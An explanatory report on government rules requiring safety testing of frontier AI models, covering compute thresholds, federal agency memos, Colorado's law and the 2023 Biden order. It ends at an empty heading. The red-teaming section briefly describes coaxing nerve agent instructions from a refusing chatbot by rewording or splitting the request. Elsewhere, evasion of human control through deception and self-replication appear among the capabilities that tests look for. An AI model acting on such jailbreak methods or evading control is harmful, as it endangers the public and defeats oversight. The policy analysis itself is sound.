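# Government Mandates for Safety Testing of Advanced AI Systems

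## What a government can require when it requires safety testing

A safety-testing mandate for artificial intelligence is a government rule that requires the developer of an advanced AI model to test it for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, usually before public release. Since 2022 governments in North America, Europe and Asia have written such rules, along with many softer arrangements that are also called mandates. Companies can choose whether to take part in a review under US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, while they can be fined for breaking the European Union's AI Act. Depending on the arrangement, a company may have to run tests, hand over the results or hold back a product until an official approves it.

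### Frontier models

Most of these rules target frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task, unlike narrow models that might only play chess or rank search results. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples of such abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

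The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide which models need testing before anyone has tested them. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow systems out of the definition, even a program that designs toxic molecules, because they thought more specific laws would suit those better. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested, as a starting point, looking at models trained with a very large amount of computing. The European Union and the Biden administration both later set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training.

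### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a given field. In cybersecurity, testers can borrow the "capture the flag" exercise used to train human specialists. They give the model a deliberately flawed computer system, tell it to find a piece of text hidden inside, and count how many such puzzles it solves as the difficulty rises. Officials can then compare the model's score with those of other models or of people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers cyber abilities among other fields.

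In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a model misbehave. For example, a red team might spend a week trying to get nerve agent instructions from a chatbot that normally refuses, by rewording the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, the method's main advantage is that a red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested. But results vary with the people on the team, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use, so a second team may not find the same failures.

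Testers can check for bias or error in one particular use of a system. If an employer uses a model to rank job applications, for example, a tester can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, and compare the rankings. The result applies only to that use, because the same model might do well at ranking applications and badly at sorting patients in a hospital. The employer or hospital can run this kind of test and often has the data for it, while the company that trained the model is usually better placed to run capability evaluations and red-teaming. No test can prove a model safe, because the testers may have missed a fault.

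### Five separate duties

"Mandatory testing" runs together five duties, which a law can impose singly or in any combination:

1. To test: the developer must run evaluations or red-teaming exercises, or pay someone else to run them.
2. To report: the developer must give the results to a government body.
3. To publish a safety framework: the developer must set out in writing which risks it tests for, which results would trigger which safeguards, and who decides.
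4. To admit outside testers: the developer must let officials or an external auditor examine the model.
5. To wait for approval: the developer may not release the model until a government agrees.

If a law requires only testing, the company can choose easy tests and release the model regardless of the results. A reporting requirement lets officials learn of a danger but gives them no power to act on it.

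Safety frameworks mostly consist of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to tightening security and restricting access if a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. The frameworks in force at the start of 2026 varied a good deal in strictness. OpenAI's called for halting development at its highest risk level until specified safeguards were in place. The chipmaker Nvidia's framework required approval from an independent committee at the highest of its five levels, but little more than documentation and periodic review at the middle level. A law that only requires companies to publish a framework therefore sets no safety standard.

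Outside testers can check whether a company's own tests were adequate, provided they get enough access. The same survey found that red teams with little access or few resources often miss faults, and that no standardised external audits of the frameworks yet existed. The state can veto a release only if the company must wait for approval, and a review period alone does not give it that power. Under Order 14409, federal agencies may have up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme stops short of licensing or preclearance, because companies choose whether to join.

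### Legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

The weakest instrument is the pledge, because a company that breaks one risks only its reputation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Pledges do change behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report* cites research which found that companies had kept earlier ones unevenly.

A purchasing condition binds any company that wants to sell to the government. American presidents have long used federal contracts to set such conditions. In 1992, for example, George H. W. Bush required contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. If the government required its suppliers to test their AI models, a company that refused would lose the government's business but could still sell to everyone else.

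An executive order can go further, but it has legal effect only if it rests on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). In practice, a president who wants to impose a requirement on private AI developers must find an existing statute broad enough to cover it.

Export controls also rest on existing statutes, and they can stop a transaction. An exporter needs a licence to send abroad any goods, software or technical knowledge that the government has listed. Many listed items have both civilian and military uses, including the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates its controls. Export controls are an awkward way to require safety testing because they are meant to govern who may receive a technology, so a developer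 could pass every safety test and still not get a licence.

With a new statute backed by fines, the legislature can define the duty it wants, name a regulator and set the penalty. A company can still release a model without approval and is punished only afterwards if it broke the law. Under licensing, as with new medicines, release is unlawful until the regulator approves it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring licences to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them, but warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation.

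A binding law can require less than a voluntary scheme requests. Order 14409 seeks access to unreleased models, which is a substantial request, but its scheme is voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding, but it mainly requires disclosure of safety frameworks and incident reports.

How long a rule lasts also depends on the legal instrument used to make it. Only Congress can repeal or amend a statute, and it must pass another statute to do so. An executive order rests on presidential power, which the next president also holds. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) notes that a new president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately. President Trump did this with President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Rules that an agency makes under a statute fall in between. To repeal one, the agency must generally publish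 a proposal, take public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court.

Executive orders can be unstable, as the policy on union notices for contractors shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) reports that Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Developers who expect a testing rule to be reversed in the same way have less reason to build lasting procedures around it.

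### Training compute as a threshold

For any testing requirement, officials need a way to tell which models it covers. Many rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

A developer can estimate the total from the design of the model. For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

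training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

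6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That estimate is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent in such estimates. An error that large would put the true figure anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, still between the two thresholds. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

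A second method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, 16,000 of these chips would take about 24 weeks to train the model in the example. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, notes that compute is difficult to estimate for more complex designs and that there is no standard method.

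### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main objection is that compute tracks capability only loosely, and more loosely as training methods change. When the EU drafted its Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research group Epoch AI. Developers have since found later stages of training that yield far more capability per operation. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, probably with less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute, so o1's total compute would be only slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

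Regulators' counts of training compute leave out some of the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a large one, and regulators typically count only the small model's training. The counts also omit inference, the compute a model uses when it runs. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries it many times and keeps the best answer, can perform like one trained with much more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that relies on heavy inference, and finds no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference.

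More recent measurements suggest that inference compute can substitute for training compute, but that it takes a lot of it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores across models and estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the larger model's score. The ratio is lower in the GPQA Diamond example, where the smaller class of model used 1.6 million tokens and the larger used 111,300, a difference of about 14 times. In both cases the gains level off, and models with more training scored higher at any given inference budget. The study came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposal for an international agreement relies on compute thresholds, but it also reports evidence against them. Cheap inference makes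 it easier to generate training data for the next model, and Ruiloba Portilla could not observe how much companies already do this.

Defenders of thresholds answer that compute can be known earlier than better measures of danger. A developer can estimate it before training begins and calculate it before release, whereas a capability evaluation can't be run until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can verify the figure without learning the developer's secrets. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve testing, then using the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that lawmakers use such thresholds mainly because they offer an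 easy, if imperfect, way to identify models in advance.

This is a persuasive defence of a filter, but missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. A dangerous model below the line may get no official scrutiny at all, whereas the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork and testing. Ord suggests adding a second, lower line for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The EU has a different safeguard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

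Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Checking that many models could strain the responsible agencies.

### Four questions to ask of any testing rule

The same four questions apply to a pledge, an order or a statute:

1. Which models does it cover, and does the line depend on compute, on measured capability or on an official's decision?
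2. Who does the testing: the developer, an external auditor or the government?
3. Who sees the results, and do they reach the public or only officials?
4. What happens if a model fails, or if the company refuses to take part?

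## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the testing rules for federal agencies

In October 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding set of principles for protecting Americans from harmful automated systems. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, included much of it in rules it imposed on those agencies. The Trump administration loosened the rules in 2025 but kept the requirement to test.

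The Blueprint has five principles:

1. Safe and effective systems: people should have protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination: systems should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another trait the law protects.
3. Data privacy: designers should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use it.
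4. Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it produced a result that affects them.
5. Human alternatives and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct mistakes.

The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The definition of "automated system" covers almost any software that makes decisions or helps people make them, regardless of training compute, so a simple formula that a city uses to rank families for public housing would count. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, pointed out that the Blueprint's long list of examples omitted generative models such as GPT, although the definition seemed to include them.

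The Blueprint opens with a legal disclaimer that it is not binding and is not US government policy. WIRED, quoted by WRAL TechWire at the time, called it "toothless against Big Tech" and said it would matter only if it changed how agencies bought and used AI.

### What "safe and effective" means in the Blueprint

The first principle deals most directly with testing. One of the failures that prompted it involved a model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. Better testing before installation could have revealed both problems.

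The Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted developers to first consult the people a system would affect, along with experts in the field and in civil rights, and to reconsider the design based on what they heard. Developers should then test the system before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use and with the staff who will operate it. Testers should compare the results with the existing procedure, often a human decision, and treat human performance as the minimum standard.

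The Blueprint recommends that the organisation keep checking the system's accuracy after deployment and be able to go back to an earlier version. Outside evaluators, including journalists, researchers and inspectors general, should get access that the owner cannot withdraw without good reason, and their results should be public whenever possible. The possible responses to a bad result should include not deploying the system or taking it out of use. The organisation makes that decision, since the Blueprint gives no official a veto.

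### M-24-10: the rules of March 2024

President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed OMB to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued these rules in 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum repeats the Blueprint's instruction about realistic test conditions almost word for word, but it required agencies to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

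The memo covered two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed uses it presumed to fall into one category or the other, such as controlling a dam, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. *AI in Action*, the government's inventory summary, reports that about 13 percent of federal AI uses came under the memo.

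Agencies, not developers, had to do the testing. An agency that could not see a product's code or data had to test it another way, such as by querying the system and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. OMB encouraged agencies to write red-teaming into contracts for generative AI but did not require it.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, called the memo an important step "but only a step", because harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked. OMB had exempted the intelligence agencies from the testing rules.

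### M-25-21: what the Trump administration changed

The repeal of Biden's order did not remove the need for a memo, because Congress had required one in the AI in Government Act of 2020. In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and makes these changes:

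| Clause | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing before use | Test in realistic conditions; do not use the AI unless results show benefits and sufficiently reduced risks | Test before use and prepare plans to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Weigh benefits against risks | Describe benefits, effects and costs; an official signs to accept the risk |
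| Independent review | By the chief AI officer, an oversight board or another suitable office | By someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and address harmful gaps | Describe any data on protected groups and possible effects on civil rights |
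| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No equivalent |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Appeal | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
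| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

Both memos require an agency to stop using AI if it cannot adequately reduce the risks. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a comparison for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the newer memo's waivers as more permissive and its monitoring as periodic rather than continuous. The texts only partly support this. Both memos use the same wording for the waiver test, which requires that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The newer memo still requires ongoing monitoring, but it drops the annual minimum.

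A less obvious change, to how agencies decide which uses are covered, may matter more. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to be covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, and only the agency's chief AI officer could overturn that presumption, after a documented risk assessment. Vought's memo applies the presumption only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency must first answer most of the question the presumption was supposed to settle. An "appropriate agency official" can also rule a use out by sending the chief AI officer written documentation.

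According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, chief AI officers are also meant to be "change agents and AI advocates". The same officials grant waivers and certify pilots, so they enforce rules on a technology they are supposed to promote.

### A benefits tool under both memos

Suppose a federal agency buys a tool that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or denial, with a caseworker making the final decision. The agency tests it on 2,000 eligible past applicants, half of them under 50 and half older. The tool wrongly recommends denial for 40 of the younger applicants and 90 of the older ones, an overall error rate of 6.5 percent. Caseworkers working alone wrongly deny 8 percent of each group.

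M-24-10 presumed the tool to be rights-impacting because its recommendations would significantly influence who got the benefit. The agency had to compare results across demographic groups. It would have found that the tool did better than caseworkers on average but worse for older people, at 9 percent. It had to correct any gap that amounted to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the tool for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. It also had to consult applicants, tell people when the tool contributed to a denial, give them a route to human review and, where practicable, let them choose a human decision from the start.

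Under M-25-21, benefits decisions are still on the list, but the agency first has to decide whether the tool's recommendation is a principal basis for the outcome. If caseworkers examine each file themselves, officials might conclude that the recommendation is not a principal basis, and none of the minimum practices would apply. If they accept that the tool is high-impact, they must test it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the caseworkers and offer an appeal. The assessment compares the tool with the existing process, so an agency could report the improvement from 8 to 6.5 percent without calculating the figure for older applicants. Anti-discrimination law still applies, and monitoring is supposed to catch violations, but the memo no longer specifies the test most likely to find one. The agency could also start with a small pilot and postpone most of these steps.

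The newer memo creates no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. Enforcement depends on OMB and the agency's own officials.

### How agencies had complied by 2026

Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 systems that agencies listed as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact.

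FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 2026 deadline and published its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact AI uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

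Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which removes the duty to test them. The Department of Energy did this for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Some of these decisions may well be right, since a records system need not affect anyone's rights.

The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had posted no update and did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment before the deadline. Waivers were rare, and agencies had little need of them because they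 could reclassify a use or miss the deadline.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged a narrow reading of the rules by advising agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review becomes the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarise and assess a candidate and strongly affect who gets the job without having to be tested.

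OPM's argument works if officials repeat the analysis themselves. But an agency usually buys such a tool to save them that work, and a hurried official may approve whatever it recommends. Under M-25-21, AI can count as high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

### Harm from one use and harm from the model

The Blueprint and the two memos are rights-based and address harm to a person from a particular use of a system. Most rules for frontier models address catastrophic capability, meaning harm that any user could do with the model, whatever its developer intended. The same language model might read benefit applications and also be able to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Comparing error rates would not reveal the second ability, nor would a cybersecurity evaluation show whether the model treats older applicants fairly.

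Critics of the rights-based approach can object that it relies on the organisation using a system to assess it. Someone planning a cyberattack will not complete an impact assessment, and a right of appeal does not help the victims. The Office of Science and Technology Policy anticipated part of this objection by asking developers to look for risks from deliberate misuse and to keep a system out of use until they had dealt with serious ones. But its testing instructions mostly concern whether a system works in its intended setting, and a model that passes such a test can still be very useful to an attacker.

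Critics also object to the cost, because every employer or agency that uses a system may have to assess it separately, whereas a developer can run one set of capability evaluations for all its customers. Supporters can reply that only the employer or agency knows the setting and has the relevant data, and that the Blueprint recommends measures in proportion to the risk.

The capability-based approach misses harm from weak systems. For example, more than 500 universities used a model to predict which students would drop out, and the model, which no frontier threshold would have covered, rated Black students as high-risk up to four times as often as otherwise similar white students. Order 14409 is even narrower because its classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps even in that area.

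Defenders of frontier rules answer that these rules were never meant to cover everyday harms. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow systems to more specific laws. Defenders also argue that a harm that could kill thousands of people justifies a check before release, even if it is unlikely. A government could require both approaches, but leaving everyday harms to specific laws works only if someone passes those laws and keeps them in force.

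### Colorado, Congress and the Council of Europe

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered private companies, unlike OMB's memos. It would have required employers and others using AI to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, and make disclosures about algorithmic discrimination, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The law firm called these duties "onerous". The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June after technology companies complained about its cost, StateScoop reported.

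In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate on the basis of protected traits and by allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The argument threatens more than one state's law, because a developer that finds a gap between groups may have to take group membership into account to correct it. No court had ruled on the argument when a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for a pause because legislators might soon rewrite the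 act.

On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the state's AI law, keeping the notice requirement but dropping the testing requirement. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the replacement as a significant reduction. Yellow Scene, a local magazine, reported that a company must tell consumers that AI played a part in a decision and explain its role, but has no duty to audit the system.

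The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy group EPIC explains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the attorney general must first write detailed rules, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue a company that breaks it. Enforcement may start later. LawFuel reports that the court's pause also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state completes its rules to file that request.

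A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), would go further than Colorado now does. It would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service, which still listed the bill as proposed legislation in July 2026.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has put similar ideas into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits countries to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives each country more choice over how to deal with other private companies. It exempts national security.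 The Biden administration signed the convention, but the United States would have to ratify it to be bound.

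## The Biden order of 2023 and its repeal

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It led to OMB's memorandum on federal agencies' own AI, and its Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful models they were training, including the results of safety tests. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had already made public commitments to the White House in which they welcomed outside oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the order went further by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to compel them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had completed a permanent reporting rule.

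### The models and computing clusters covered

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", a category close to frontier models. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined these as models that were trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could do many kinds of work. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

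The order also set provisional numerical thresholds, which the Commerce Secretary was to replace and keep up to date:

- Models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA: more than 10²³ operations.
- Computing clusters: machines in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

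The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gave no reason, but specialised biology models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a dangerous one might be trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster at the threshold could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At 40 percent of its top speed, it would need about a month. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that speed, a company would need roughly 50,000 chips to reach the threshold. But Nvidia's figure includes the effect of sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and doubles the nominal speed. Without sparsity, the company would need about 100,000 chips.

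The thresholds did not fit the definition perfectly. Morrison Foerster thought the drafters had probably assumed that any model above a threshold would also be a dual-use foundation model. That assumption is doubtful for biological models. By the usual approximation, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, the threshold for biology, but the model has fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition.

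### What companies had to report

The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such models or showed an intention to do so. The companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical attack and hacking;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them from theft;
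- how the model performed in red-teaming, and what they had done to improve the results and strengthen security.

Owners of large clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster, even if they did not train models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for red-teaming. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on specified dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself or spread.

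Section 4.2 therefore required companies to report tests but not to run any. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no results on that subject to report. The order set no passing score, and companies did not yet have a common standard for the tests. It also did not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model or give an official the power to stop them. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a stricter policy in an interview for *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). He said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar".

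The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) cites the analyst Michael Klare, who argued that poor red-team results might deter large customers such as the Defense Department from buying a model.

A separate part of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden based this part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over foreign hacking, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act did not affect it.

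### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Title I allows the president to make companies fill certain orders ahead of others, and Title III provides loans and subsidies to expand production. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 4.2 most likely relied on Title VII, which includes a power to collect information.

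Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to demand information and reports, and to inspect records and property, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence over the years, and it now includes homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

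The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency responsible for the reports, made the government's case for requiring them in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS argued that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, missile launchers and signals intelligence equipment, and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know who was developing such models and whether to encourage more development. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on. It also had to prepare for enemies using such models, for example to develop weapons.

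Many Republicans rejected this use of the act. In February 2024, Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, and 19 other Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary (Route Fifty, *States clash over what responsible AI looks like*, 2024). According to the Utah Attorney General's published account, they argued that the act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the reporting rule an abuse of the act and asked BIS to withdraw it.

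*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives a fuller legal argument. It argues that Section 705 is broad but covers only information needed to enforce or administer the act, so the information must serve the act's purpose of keeping critical goods available.

 

Presidents had used the Defense Production Act for physical goods in short supply, such as minerals in the Korean War and ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas AI was a booming market. Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. By the same standard, the brief also faults Trump for using the act to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden for using it to speed up baby formula production.

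Mehra also expected the courts to be sceptical. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear connection, or "nexus", between an executive order and the purposes of the statute it relies on. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. The Supreme Court has mostly applied that doctrine to agencies' regulations, but Mehra thought judges might extend it to executive orders.

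In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Charlie Bullock (2024) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued instead that critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal. Bullock accepted that a permanent reporting duty was new, since the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. But Bullock found nothing in the act that forbids continuous surveys or limits the act to military production. Presidents of both parties had used its other powers for non-military purposes, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

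Bullock has the stronger argument about the reports that section 4.2 listed. Mehra's evidence that the order pursued vague social aims comes largely from its opening sections, which discuss fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content. Section 4.2 covered stolen weights, biological weapons and software flaws, which are much closer to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thought a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The critics have a stronger case against open-ended questions that continue indefinitely, because officials could gradually start asking about matters further from defence. Section 705 is a power to obtain information, so it would offer little support for a rule that made companies wait for approval.

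The courts never settled whether the reporting requirement was lawful. Bullock pointed out that a challenge would probably have to come from one of the companies that had to report, and none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

### The first survey and the proposed quarterly rule

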